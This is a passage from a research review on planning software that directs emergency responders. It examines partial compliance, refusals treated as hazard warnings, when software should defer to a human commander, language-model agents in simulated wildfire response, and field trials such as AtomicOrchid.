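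Now suppose that the same compliance level, $\theta$, applies to the order to enter, and that a crew that ignores this order stays outside. Advising entry is then worth $\theta(30\theta - 20) + 4(1-\theta)$. The break-even point is still 80 percent, but the value is lowest, at minus 0.8, when compliance is 40 percent. A crew that never follows HQ's orders stays safely outside, but one that sometimes follows them may enter the building and then ignore the order to leave.

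An example from Grand-Clément and Pauphilet follows the same pattern. People's existing habits, the baseline, are worth 0.5, and the advice is worth 0.55 if they always follow it. If they follow it less than 95 percent of the time, but more than never, giving the advice produces a worse result than leaving them alone. At about 48 percent compliance, the result is only 0.27. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, at any level of partial compliance, there is no limit across problems to how far advice designed for full compliance can fall below the baseline.

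Advice designed for the actual compliance level avoids this. It never does worse than the baseline, because the software can always recommend what people already do. Its value also never falls as compliance rises. The best advice changes in jumps as compliance changes. When compliance is close enough to full, the ordinary plan is still best. In the hazard-zone example, this is true when compliance is above 80 percent.

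The optimal advice is the same whether people decide at random each time or an imaginary opponent chooses when they comply, as long as the opponent cannot push compliance below $\theta$. This assumes that each random decision is independent of earlier ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave open the case of people who decide at random once and then stick to it, which can give a very different answer. If 60 percent of crews always obey HQ and the rest never do, every crew that enters the building also leaves it, and advising entry is worth 7.6. If every crew obeys 60 percent of its orders, the same advice is worth 0.4. The average compliance rate is the same in both cases, so HQ also needs to know whether disobedience is concentrated in a few crews or spread across all of them.

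The harm from ignoring partial compliance also depends on what people habitually do when they don't follow the plan. In a standard machine-repair problem, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet found losses of up to 13.34 percent when the operator habitually never repaired the machine, and up to 4.01 percent when the operator repaired it after it broke down. In a simplified medical problem, the loss reached 6.52 percent when the habit was to always give a low dose and was close to zero when it was to always give a high one. By the same logic, headquarters can tolerate more disobedience from crews that withdraw when in doubt than from crews that press on.

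A planner can ignore partial compliance when its decisions don't affect what happens next and people are equally likely to follow any advice. Partial compliance then lowers the value of every option without changing which is best. The choice between plans A and B did not meet the second condition, because the team was much more likely to accept B.

### Refusals as warnings

Software that predicts refusals may also keep HQ from learning about dangers. A crew may refuse a task because a stairwell is burning, and the refusal may be HQ's only way to find out. In Wu and colleagues' model, a refusal adds one to a counter and leaves the state of the incident unchanged. The program can then offer the same task to another crew without raising its estimate of the danger. If it has learned that experienced firefighters tend to refuse such tasks, it may stop offering them, and the warning would never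 arrive. It would favour crews that are likely to accept, perhaps because they don't recognize the danger.

Suppose that one building in ten is unsafe, and that crews refuse to enter 80 percent of unsafe buildings and 10 percent of safe ones. After one refusal, the probability that the building is unsafe is $0.08/(0.08+0.09)$, or 47 percent. If a second crew independently refuses, the probability rises to 88 percent. A program that treats refusals only as preferences would leave the probability at 10 percent.

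Refusals also distort the record of what crews accept. In this example, only 2.4 percent of the buildings that crews agree to enter are unsafe. If a service saw this low figure and took away the right to refuse, its crews would enter unsafe buildings four times as often.

Software often lacks information that people on the job have. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026), a study of dispatchers who send out specialist medical teams, found that people regularly pass on what the field teams are doing, but that this information is kept only in human memory. Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, proves that when people have private information, advice that leaves them a choice can beat any order from the software. In the proof, one of two treatments will work, each with probability one half, and only the clinician can see which.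 She succeeds every time if the software leaves the choice to her, but an order to give everybody the same treatment succeeds only half the time. The advantage depends on her judgement, since a clinician who read the signs correctly 60 percent of the time would beat the order by only ten percentage points.

Overrides can also make results worse. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71 percent of the time and reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. However, their overrides raised profits on growing products, probably because the tool had little sales history for them.

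One reply to the objection is that the refusals Wu and colleagues had seen in earlier trials all came when an instruction would have split an existing team or paired players with people farther away. Those refusals were not warnings, so a planner that avoids such instructions loses little information about hazards. But AtomicOrchid was a poor test of whether refusals carry warnings, because HQ knew more about the hazard than the players did. At a real fire, the responders may know more than HQ.

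The software can also use predicted refusals to improve its plans. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where software recommended box sizes without considering whether items could be folded or compressed. Workers sometimes overruled it and packed the order in a smaller box. The researchers predicted which recommendations workers would probably overrule and changed them, which cut overrides by 19.3 percent and packing time by 4.5 percent. Warehouse workers could act on what they knew about an item by choosing another box, but a firefighter who refuses to enter a building has to get the reason to headquarters before it can help the next crew.

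The planner can also leave part of the decision to the responders. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) presents a system that narrows a person's options and lets them choose from those that remain. A pair of responders could receive two or three suitable targets and reject one behind a burning stairwell without refusing the whole plan. This is harder when several pairs have to coordinate their movements, because each pair's choice affects what the others can do.

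HQ could also test whether refusals reflect information that the software lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents such a test and applies it to doctors' decisions to admit or discharge 3,617 emergency-room patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The study formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine characteristics used in a risk score. Swapping the decisions within a pair would have increased the number of errors in 42 pairs and reduced it in 2, so the doctors were using something that the score left out. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed this, because the doctors made the right decision for only 55 percent of patients, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 did so for 60 percent.

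A fire service could pair each refused assignment with an accepted one that looked the same to the planner, then check which site turned out to be more dangerous. It would often lack the data, though. The hospitals could see whether a discharged patient came back, but if nobody enters a building after a refusal, HQ may never learn whether it was safe.

Much of the research on learning from refusals treats them as evidence about the person refusing. In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026), departures from advice reveal people's incentives, and in *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Task-Assignment with Uncertain Execution Times and Preferences* (2025), a central planner learns from earlier assignments what each agent prefers and can do. *When not to help* (2025), which models when software should withhold advice, assumes that the advice is always correct, so ignoring it can never prevent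 a mistake. In emergency work, a planner has to distinguish a medic who refuses because she dislikes her new partner from one who refuses because she has seen the floor sag. Only the second refusal should change other crews' instructions, and the planner can't tell which kind it has received if the medic can only press a reject button without giving a reason.

### Learning how people respond

A planner that adjusts for compliance needs an estimate of how much responders comply. Records may not provide one, because when the advice matches what people would have done anyway, nobody can tell whether they followed it. If a crew was already leaving the building when it was ordered out, its departure is not evidence of whether it obeys orders to leave.

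Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that HQ doesn't need to know the exact compliance rate. If it knows only a range, it gets the best worst-case result by designing its advice for the lowest rate in that range. With an estimate of 70 to 95 percent, the planner would design for 70 percent and so keep the crew out of the hazard zone.

In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a program that initially assumes full compliance and lowers its estimate when people ignore its advice, with separate estimates for each situation and type of advice. They prove that it finds nearly optimal advice after a limited number of attempts. But at a hazard zone, it would send crews in until enough of them had failed to come out on time, so a planner of this kind would have to learn in simulations or exercises. The program can also withhold advice. In one version, each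 piece of advice carries a small penalty, and the program gives advice only if the expected gain is at least as large as the penalty. It therefore doesn't advise experts who don't need help or people who are unlikely to listen.

Planners can also learn from existing records of how people responded to advice, as *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) proposes for drivers. Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, estimate both how often people ignore advice and what they do instead. They also show how an upper limit on non-compliance can rule out bad recommendations before the program uses any records. The program drops a recommendation if following it would be so much worse than following another that people's deviations could not make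 up the difference. In a simulated driving problem with five possible recommendations, this left one when drivers complied 90 percent of the time, three at 80 percent, four at 65 percent and all five at 45 percent.

All these methods become less reliable if the planner's own instructions change people's willingness to comply. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model this for health apps that send daily recommendations. A patient's capacity to engage, $x$, changes from one day to the next:

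$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t + c\,d_t + w_t$$

In the version with one treatment, $u_t$ is 1 if the app makes a recommendation, $d_t$ is 1 if the patient follows it, and $w_t$ is random variation. $a$ sets how much capacity carries over. A negative $b$ means recommendations are a burden even when the patient ignores them, while $c$ is negative if following them is tiring and positive if it builds a habit. The chance of compliance rises with $x$ along an S-shaped curve. On the standard logistic curve, it is 50 percent when $x$ is 0, 73 percent when $x$ is 1 and 88 percent when $x$ is 2.

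Pulick and colleagues tested their planning method on synthetic patients based on data from a trial to reduce sitting at work. Simpler methods that ignored these effects did well enough for some types of patient, but in the worst cases the new method's losses were two to three times smaller than those of the next best. The new method relies on daily reports from patients to measure $x$, and headquarters would not have such reports from a crew in a burning building. If the same pattern holds for crews, a planner that sends many minor instructions could push compliance below 80 percent before it orders anyone out of a hazard zone.

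## Simulated disasters: when software should decide and when it should ask the commander

A planner takes up people's attention whether it is instructing a crew or asking the commander a question. If it refers a decision to headquarters, it may get a better answer than its own, but the crew has to wait. With adjustable autonomy, decision authority can pass between software and humans during an operation, so the software makes some decisions itself and asks about others. For emergencies, researchers have studied this mostly in simulation, where they can run the same fire many times with authority divided differently.

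### How long to wait for an answer

The theory came out of Electric Elves, an office system described in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002). The system gave each member of a research group a software assistant that could reschedule meetings and volunteer its user for presentations. At first, an assistant that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then set a five-minute limit, after which the assistant made the decision. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

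Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence planned in advance that sets who decides, how long the software waits for an answer and what happens if none comes. In their notation, H(5)A means that the software asks the human, waits up to five minutes and decides itself if it gets no answer. A strategy can also include a step that allows more time for the decision, such as postponing the meeting.

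For a strategy that asks the human and waits until time $T$, the expected value is

$$EU(T) = \int_0^T p(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt + \left(1 - \int_0^T p(t)\,dt\right)[Q_A - W(T)]$$

$Q_H$ and $Q_A$ are the quality of the human's decision and the software's, $W(t)$ is the harm done by waiting until time $t$, and $p(t)$ describes how likely the human is to answer at each moment. The first term covers cases where the human answers in time, and the second covers cases where the human does not.

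Suppose a commander's choice of where to send a crew is worth 10 points and the software's choice is worth 6. The commander takes five minutes to answer on average, and the chance of an answer in the next minute is the same however long the software has already waited. The fire is growing, so a delay of $t$ minutes subtracts $0.1t^2$ points. If the software decides at once, the result is worth 6 points. If it always waits for the commander, the average is 5, because a few very late answers lose many points. If it waits up to four minutes for an answer before deciding itself, the average is 7.25.

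The best limit is four minutes because, after that, waiting loses more points than it gains. The software gains 4 points if the commander answers, and answers arrive at a rate of 0.2 per minute, so waiting gains 0.8 points per minute. After $t$ minutes, the delay loses $0.2t$ points per minute, which reaches 0.8 at four minutes. If the commander took an hour to answer on average, the best limit would be 20 seconds. If the software's own choice were worth only 1 point, it would be nine minutes. In Electric Elves, users took about five minutes to answer at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device, so no single limit could have worked well.

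A time limit doesn't always help. If delay lost a steady 0.5 points per minute, waiting would always gain more than it lost, and the software should wait as long as necessary. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that when losses from delay don't accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant, software that has handed over a decision should not take it back. Fires tend to accelerate, so a limit makes sense for them.

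Suppose that after four minutes a crew could hold the fire back, so that the harm from further delay started again from its original slow rate. The software could then wait another four minutes for an answer, which is worth 1.25 points more than deciding immediately. Holding the fire back is therefore worthwhile if it carries a penalty of less than 1.25 points. Scerri and colleagues found in one version of their model that gaining time in this way helps most when an answer is neither very likely nor very unlikely.

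The final version of Electric Elves used a Markov decision process to choose its strategies and ran for more than six months. Users could also forbid an assistant from taking particular actions. A commander could use the same kind of rule to stop a planner from sending a crew into a burning building without approval, even if the planner calculated that this was the best option.

The calculation above covers one question waiting for one person, but a commander may face many at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several software agents competing for one human's attention. An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer itself. The model assumes that the human's answers stay equally reliable throughout, which is doubtful for a commander ten hours into a fire.

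### A commander with too many fire engines

In *The Future of Disaster Response*, Schurr, Marecki and colleagues extended these strategies to a whole team. Their 2005 system, DEFACTO, gave each fire engine in a simulated city its own software and let a human commander allocate engines to fires. They compared four strategies:

- Under A<sub>T</sub>, the software team made every allocation.
- Under H, the commander made every allocation.
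- Under AH, each engine's software acted individually and passed to the commander any task it could not perform immediately.
- Under A<sub>T</sub>H, the whole software team tried to allocate a task before passing it to the commander.

Three volunteers played the commander, with teams of 4, 6 and 10 engines. Every run began with the same fires and lasted 15 minutes. Each volunteer did three runs for every combination of team size and human strategy, 27 in all, and the score was the number of buildings saved.

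With four engines, the strategies that involved a commander did better than the software alone, which saved about 50 buildings. With ten engines, the software alone beat every other strategy for two of the three volunteers. The software alone saved more buildings each time the team grew, but for two volunteers, both shared strategies saved fewer with six engines than with four, then recovered with ten.

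A companion report, *The DEFACTO System* (2005), looks for the cause of that drop. With six engines instead of four, the two commanders generally sent fewer engines to each fire. Several engines put out a fire faster than one or two, so a commander who spread a larger team over more fires could lose more buildings. The commanders were mostly no less active with the larger team. Under AH, one gave 146 allocations with four engines and 144 with six, but under A<sub>T</sub>H the other's allocations fell from 116 to 58.

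An earlier study had concluded that human involvement always helped such teams. The DEFACTO experiments give good reason to doubt that, but three volunteers and three runs per combination are too few to establish the team size at which a commander becomes a hindrance. The commanders may also have performed worse because they saw only a flat map. In a separate test, 20 people used the map to allocate engines to two burning buildings, and 90 percent changed their allocation after seeing a three-dimensional view. Schurr and colleagues suggest testing a commander with a small team first and using the result to choose a strategy for larger teams. A fire service could do this in training.

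### Disagreement with seconds left

These strategies treat a human decision as final, even when the software has evidence that it is a mistake. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) added disagreement to the model. After the human or the software makes a decision, the model records whether the other agrees. If they disagree, the software can carry out the decision anyway or spend time trying to resolve the disagreement. This may take longer than expected, and a resolution after the deadline has no value.

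Earlier planners divided time into steps, but long steps can miss the last useful moment and very short ones create too many states to compute. RIAACT instead calculates the best action for every moment before the deadline. In one example, resolving a disagreement took nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five. Under the best policy, the software would hand a decision to the human until 3.9 seconds before the deadline, and a human who already had authority would keep it until 3.6 seconds before. If the software had decided and the human disagreed, it was worth trying to resolve the disagreement when at least 14.8 seconds remained.

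The researchers then tested RIAACT in DEFACTO with six engines and a simulated commander, who had already made a decision that the software disputed. The fires would spread out of control in 8.7 seconds. Over 50 runs, RIAACT saved more buildings than always accepting the commander's decision or always rejecting it, but its advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve. When resolving the disagreement took 3 seconds on average (standard deviation 1), it almost always finished in time. At 12 seconds (standard deviation 2), it had about a 5 percent chance of finishing in time.

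In these runs, the researchers simulated resolving a disagreement as a random delay followed by a better decision, and they assumed that half of the software's objections were useful. A real commander might ignore a sound objection or give way to a bad one. The result supports checking a disputed order when there is time, but the size of the benefit depends on how good the objections are.

### Sharing control of 200 searchers

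Software and a person can also share control without stopping work to ask a question. Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, asked people to supervise 200 simulated searchers looking for five missing people in a wilderness. The searchers reported objects they found, and the supervisor judged whether each came from a missing person's backpack. The researchers varied who could change how independently the searchers worked. Only the software could under "adaptive autonomy", only the supervisor could under "adjustable autonomy" (which they define more narrowly than usual), and both could under "mixed initiative".

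In the first experiment, with 12 participants, the arrangement made no significant difference to finding the missing people. For the second, with 18 participants and 72 ten-minute searches, the researchers slowed the searchers and halved their chance of noticing anything they passed.

| Second experiment | Software controls | Supervisor controls | Both control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground covered | almost 90% | under 55% | 63% |
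| Time searchers stood idle | none | 18% | none |
| Average time to judge a find, in simulation steps | 163 | 923 | 550 |

Mixed control now had the highest probability of success, at about 57 percent. This measure combines where a missing person is likely to be with how likely the searchers are to spot them there. Supervisor-only control came second, and software-only control came last even though it covered the most ground. Supervisors concentrated the search on promising areas, but when they had sole control, searchers who finished an area waited for orders.

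The advantage of mixed control depended on the difficulty of the search, because human judgement adds little when a simple sweep finds most things. The advantage appeared only after changes to the simulation that, as Hardin and Goodrich acknowledge, made it less realistic. They also give three conditions for mixed control to work: the human and the software must be good at different things, the searchers must be able to make progress without waiting, and the human must be able to direct many of them quickly.

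Supervisors often sent searchers a long way when others were closer. This did little harm with 200 searchers who walked at a constant speed on any terrain and never tired. It would probably do more harm with a crew of eight firefighters.

### Language models as commanders

Newer simulations use language models to plan the work. *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI* (Ji, Hyun and Chen, 2026) presents ORCH and tests it in the largest of these, an expanded version of CREW-Wildfire, which Hyun, Waytowich and Chen (2025) built to test how large groups of language-model agents work together. The expanded simulator has 25 missions, carried out entirely by software. They range from cutting down trees to a combined operation in which 25 firefighters, 10 drones, 10 helicopters and 5 bulldozers must find a fire and a water source, rescue civilians and put the fire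 out.

ORCH organizes the agents for these missions into a chain of command, which a human expert or a language model designs before each mission. Some managers divide up work that units can do at the same time, such as searching different areas. Others put the work in order, so that drones find the fire before helicopters fly crews to it. Workers report to their managers at every step, and the managers revise the assignments. The researchers tested ORCH with eight language models and measured mission results, speed, area explored and the amount of computing used.

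The agents succeeded in 53.1 percent of 1,000 runs when a human designed their chain of command, and in 42.2 percent when one language model designed it and another checked it. Four earlier methods succeeded in 6.9 to 13.5 percent. Wrong allocation of tasks caused failure in 8.4 percent of runs with the human design and 21 percent with the checked machine design, according to a language model's classification that nobody independently verified. The human expert improved the results without delaying any decision, because the expert finished before the mission began. The best version still failed in almost half of its runs, and its managers could not consult a commander.

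Other tests also leave out human responders. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (2026), a language model directs drones and ground robots through almost 14 hours of simulated time, while a fire spreads and groups of residents need to be escorted to safety. It can assign some robots to a standard search algorithm instead of planning every move. *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?* (2025) gives its agents the location and condition of every victim, which removes much of the uncertainty of a real rescue. In *DispatchMAS* (2025), language models play both the emergency caller and the dispatcher.

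In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) had a language model direct people, but only in a computer game. Thirteen participants from a university each played three 15-minute rounds. In two of the rounds, they could ask the model for directions, which it gave in the style of a radio coordinator. With its help, players scored higher and rescued more victims per move, but the total number of victims saved did not rise significantly.

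The model's planning may have contributed little to the higher scores. When players asked for advice, they also saw the victims' health for five seconds, information they did not have in the round without assistance. Another program had already worked out which victims players could reach in time, and the researchers had given the model a fixed order of priorities. Eye tracking showed that players shifted attention to the chat window. Those who had done well in earlier attention tests kept checking the scene for themselves, while the others relied on the advice more passively.

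In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), ten operators described what they wanted, a language model turned it into a plan for three simulated drones, and the drones moved only after the operator confirmed. Compared with entering detailed commands, this cut the time per task by about 64 percent and the operators' reported workload by about 43 percent. Most of the saving presumably came from no longer writing commands by hand, so these figures don't measure how much time the approval step took.

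Some evaluations test knowledge that a planner would need without asking the model to run an incident. *FireWorldBench* (2026) asks multimodal models to answer questions and write reports about simulated fires, and finds clear weaknesses in physical reasoning and problem solving. *Empowering LLM Agents with Geospatial Awareness* (2025) compares language models with simpler forecasting methods at predicting the next day's personnel and cost for a wildfire. Predicting how many people a fire will have is easier to score than judging how many it needs, because the actual number counts as the correct answer even if the fire was understaffed. *AI4Fire* (2026) found no earlier work that had tested one set of current models across fire tasks under the same conditions.

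The choice of score matters in military planning too. *WARBENCH* (2026) criticises researchers for judging language-model planners mainly by tactical success. A planner rewarded for enemy casualties or captured ground may favour attrition despite heavy losses, and the score would not show whether its plan was lawful.

In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) propose a design for the Brazilian armed forces in which a human must approve any recommendation that would affect operations or weapons. They have not built or tested a prototype, but their evaluation plan includes measuring how long approval takes and how often humans override the software. Those measurements would help a designer calculate when asking is worth the delay.

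### Crews that always obey

In DEFACTO, the fire engines carried out whatever allocation they received. Hardin and Goodrich's searchers abandoned one area for another as often as the supervisor liked. ORCH's workers can object that a task is impossible or beyond their abilities, and the manager then revises the plan until they stop objecting. But they don't fear the fire or want to stay with friends. Coordination and communication failures accounted for only 0.7 percent of ORCH's runs, whereas the human players in AtomicOrchid's early sessions usually didn't answer headquarters.

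Simulating crews that always obey can also distort the answer to when software should ask the commander. In the earlier example, the commander's decision was worth 10 and the software's 6, assuming the crew would carry out either. Suppose instead that crews follow 95 percent of the commander's orders and 80 percent of the software's, and that an ignored order is worth nothing. The two decisions are then worth 9.5 and 4.8, and the best time limit rises from 4 minutes to 4.7. If crews trusted the software more than the commander, the limit would fall. A simulation can calculate the limit from those two rates, but researchers have to measure the rates with people who are free to ignore orders.

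## Field trials in which software instructs responders directly

AtomicOrchid's designers measured how often players followed a planner's instructions when they were free to ignore them. In the first trials with the planner, headquarters (HQ) was on the loop, so the planner sent instructions straight to players' phones.

### A radioactive cloud on a campus

The game took place on 400 by 400 metres of a British university campus, with lawns, paths, buildings and a lake. Each session had eight players in randomly assigned roles: two medics, two firefighters, two soldiers and two transporters. They had 30 minutes to bring 16 virtual targets to two drop-off zones before a virtual radioactive cloud covered the area. Each target needed two players with the right pair of roles. The cloud moved the same way in every session.

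Each player's phone showed their health score and a map of the other players and the targets. The designers showed the cloud only to HQ so that HQ and the field would have to talk. HQ's text messages went to everybody. The planner's instructions appeared as a pop-up on the phone, with a partner's name, a target number and a rough direction.

Most of the players were students, who received £15 each. They ran, screamed and showed stress when they couldn't save a target, so the game created some urgency. But nobody was in danger, and players didn't have to carry the weight of a casualty because the targets existed only on the screen.

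### With and without the planner

Three papers describe trials of this version: *Social Implications of Agent-based Planning Support for Human Teams* (Jiang, Fischer and colleagues, 2014) and later accounts by Ramchurn and colleagues and by Fischer and colleagues. They appear to cover the same two sessions. Fischer and colleagues present their account as a shortened version of the 2014 results, and Ramchurn and colleagues refer readers to the 2014 paper for the detailed analysis of the recordings. Ramchurn and colleagues report 12 and 11 rescued targets, and Jiang and colleagues count 21 rescues on the planner's instructions and 2 without, so both total 23. The evidence therefore comes from 16 players and one hour of play.

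Ramchurn and colleagues compared these sessions with a third, in which eight other players had only a human at HQ to direct them.

| | Without planner | With planner, first group | With planner, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets rescued | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Average final health | 40 | 91 | 72 |
| Lowest final health | 0 | 64 | 41 |
| Times players changed teams | 6 | 4 | 9 |

The human at HQ had little success directing the group without a planner. HQ sent 43 messages that allocated tasks, and only two led to a rescue. Players discussed 15 of the messages, and when they tried to follow one they often misunderstood it. They arranged the other six rescues among themselves. So the planner did better than a group that largely organized itself, which is a lower standard than a well-run command post.

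Speed may explain part of the planner's advantage. The planner produced new tasks automatically when a team delivered a target, and one pair received its next instruction seven seconds after a drop-off. Without the planner, a human at HQ had to notice the drop-off, choose a target, check the cloud and type a message. HQ staff who worked this way said afterwards that they had too many things to keep track of.

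Three sessions are too few to show how much the planner helped. If it had made no difference, the group without it would still have come last one time in three. The two groups with the planner faced the same cloud but finished 19 health points apart, so groups varied a lot. In each session, a different member of the research team ran HQ to imitate an experienced commander, and knew whether the group had the planner. Ramchurn and colleagues say they wanted to see how people dealt with the software and weren't seeking statistical significance. The difference in health is easier to believe than the difference in rescues, because the planner was built to keep players out of the cloud.

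### When players followed instructions

Jiang and colleagues used video and game logs to check how players responded to each of 51 instructions. Players followed 30 and completed 21 of those tasks. Compliance depended heavily on whether players had already started another task and whether the instruction involved re-teaming, which meant leaving their current partners to join others.

| What the instruction required | Instructions | Followed | Compliance |
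|---|---|---|---|
| A new task for an existing team | 23 | 21 | 91% |
| Re-teaming after a finished task | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Interrupting a task | 18 | 4 | 22% |

Most of the interruptions also required re-teaming, so the last figure reflects both.

Distance also mattered. In 17 cases the new partner was far away and out of sight, and players followed only one of these instructions, rejecting 11 and ignoring five. In the other 34 cases they followed 29, or 85 percent. Existing teams were presumably always together, so 11 of these 34 instructions involved either joining a new partner nearby or interrupting a task without a distant partner. Players followed eight of the 11. They seem to have objected much less to changing partners than to having to go and find one.

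Ramchurn and colleagues found that the suggested partners were 12 metres apart on average when players accepted and 86 metres apart when they refused. Eighty-six metres is about a minute's walk, so physical effort can't be the whole explanation. Ten of the 11 refusals also came when an instruction interrupted a task, and 11 cases are too few to separate the effect of distance from the effect of interruption. All 51 instructions went to the same 16 players, so one stubborn pair could noticeably shift the percentages.

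One player's attempt to change teams shows why a short walk could be hard. The planner assigned her to a partner who was out of sight. She stayed near her current group, pacing and turning back and forth, until the new partner texted to ask where she was and another player pointed out the message. She then set off with that player. She found her new partner two minutes later, but the planner had already given that person another task, so the new team never formed. She had seemed to feel obliged to follow the planner's instructions and had turned down another player's invitation.

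Jiang and colleagues call this a hidden social cost. Players felt more obliged to explain themselves to the people beside them than to a name on a screen, and leaving a group politely takes time. The planner's model accounted for walking but not for this time.

An officer who relied on the accept and reject buttons would have misjudged how often players complied. Players did not follow 21 instructions but rejected only 11, so almost half of the non-compliance went unreported. They followed 30 instructions, but both partners pressed accept for only 24.

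HQ had even less influence than the planner. Over the two sessions, it sent 16 messages about who should do which task, and players carried out five. Six of the messages repeated the planner's instructions, five contradicted them, and five concerned later moves. Because HQ had to type into a public chat while the planner had its own pop-ups with buttons, the result does not show that people trust software more than a commander. It does show that a human on the loop can watch a plan go wrong without being able to stop it. HQ staff said they felt they were supporting the planner rather than controlling it, and most of their other messages warned players about the cloud or gave them safe routes.

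### Five instructions in two minutes

In the recordings, one pair disagreed about whether to obey. A player called AW in the transcript set off with a partner, HB, for target 44. Seventeen seconds later, the planner split them up and sent AW to the same target with another player, KD. The change went smoothly because AW and HB had walked only a few steps, both had new instructions, and their new partners were in sight. HQ had just texted that target 44 was out of reach, but AW and KD decided to try because the planner had assigned it again.

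The planner reversed the change less than half a minute after they started walking. AW laughed and turned back to find HB. KD pointed out that they could "just decline and carry on", and they both rejected the instruction. The planner then assigned AW to target 46 with a third player and, six seconds later, to target 37 with a fourth. "Do they know we are already on the task?" KD asked. He read out a message from HQ that they wouldn't reach target 44, and suggested going to 46. AW replied that he had a task with somebody else and walked away. KD, who had no new task, followed him.

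In two minutes, AW had received five instructions involving four partners and three targets. The early changes could not have gained much. Either HB or KD could help AW with target 44, so they must have had the same role, and they were standing close together. Small movements, or random variation in the planner's simulations, would have been enough to make it switch from one to the other. A small penalty for reassigning people, like the one Yuan and colleagues later included in their program, would probably have prevented this.

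The two changes of partner also went differently because of who received instructions. When AW left HB, both had new instructions, but when he left KD, only AW did, and KD tried to keep the team together. Jiang and colleagues recommend that a planner give both members of a team new partners at once and avoid interrupting tasks. They did not test either recommendation in these sessions.

### How one refusal affects everyone

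When a player rejected an instruction, the program barred that player from the target for one minute and computed a new plan for all eight players, so other teams could lose their tasks. Refusals caused about a quarter of the new plans, with Jiang and colleagues counting 6 of 25 and Ramchurn and colleagues counting 8 of 32.

Refusals can also cause more refusals. A new plan may interrupt pairs that are already walking, and players rejected 10 of the 18 instructions that interrupted a task. If every refusal triggered a new plan that interrupted two other pairs, and those pairs refused at the same rate, each plan would lead to 1.1 further refusals on average. The reshuffling might then never settle. The trials did not reach that point, since most new plans followed a completed rescue, but a planner with 80 responders has many more pairs to interrupt than one with eight.

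Players did not seem to realize how their refusals affected others. Some thought that rejecting an instruction would restore the previous arrangement, and others expected to get a new partner for the same target. One team agreed to ignore all further instructions after the planner tried to interrupt its task.

Ramchurn and colleagues take a more favourable view of the reject button. They report that after nine of the 11 refusals, the program produced a plan that fitted the player's current team, and in the other two cases a second refusal was enough. They regard this as a strength because they believe players would otherwise have ignored the planner. However, their count measures how well replanning served the people who refused and leaves out the teams that lost their tasks as a result. The AW and KD episode also shows that a refusal did not always keep even the refusing pair together.

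A planner that never interrupted anyone could not redirect a team when the wind changed, though it would avoid much of this trouble. One solution would be to interrupt only when the gain is large, such as keeping two people out of the cloud, and to tell them the reason. The AtomicOrchid pop-ups did not include reasons, so players could not tell an urgent change from one that saved a few steps.

### A planner that expected refusals

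Wu and colleagues tried a different remedy in two pilot runs, each with a different group of eight players. One group used ordinary replanning, and the other used the researchers' two-pass planner, which tended to keep existing teams together.

| | Ordinary replanning | Refusal-aware planner |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 8 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 75% in 19 minutes | 80% in 17 minutes |
| Average final health | 80% | No loss |

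The refusal-aware planner did better on every measure, but there was only one run of each kind. In a game with 16 to 20 targets, the difference of five percentage points is about one task, and one faster or more agreeable group could account for all of it. Wu and colleagues say that the runs were not meant to be statistically conclusive.

The fall from eight refusals to none is larger, and it fits the planner's design, since the planner had learned from earlier trials which instructions players refuse. But counting refusals is a poor way to measure compliance, because players ignored or failed to complete almost half of the unfollowed instructions in the on-the-loop sessions without refusing them. A better test would apply Jiang and colleagues' video analysis to many more groups and check whether keeping teams together ever left a target without the right people.

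### Correct advice that players ignored

Before AtomicOrchid had a planner, some of the same researchers had studied spoken instructions in a street game. *Team Reactions to Voiced Agent Instructions in a Pervasive Game* (Moran, Pantidi and colleagues, 2013) describes Cargo, in which teams of six to eight players had an hour to collect points at 14 stations around a British city centre while avoiding people who played police officers. At some stations, players who checked in lost all their points. A program phoned players and recommended stations in a synthetic voice, but never one where they would lose points.

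Over two sessions, 112 players received 1,310 calls, about one per player every five minutes. Researchers followed and filmed four teams. Although the advice was always correct, players often ignored it. The program often sent members of the same team to different stations, and some players suspected that the calls were a trick to separate them. Others thought the recommended station was too far away, received the call while running, or misheard the voice in the noisy street. One player misheard a message and thought the team had lost all its points. When this turned out to be untrue, he told the others that the program was lying.

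A player who went to a different station heard this mentioned in the next call, along with a question about whether she trusted the caller. Some players found these calls intimidating. A few were so anxious to obey that when they went with their team to a station the program had not sent them to, they did not check in. One team tested whether obedience mattered by having one member follow every call exactly while the others went wherever they liked.

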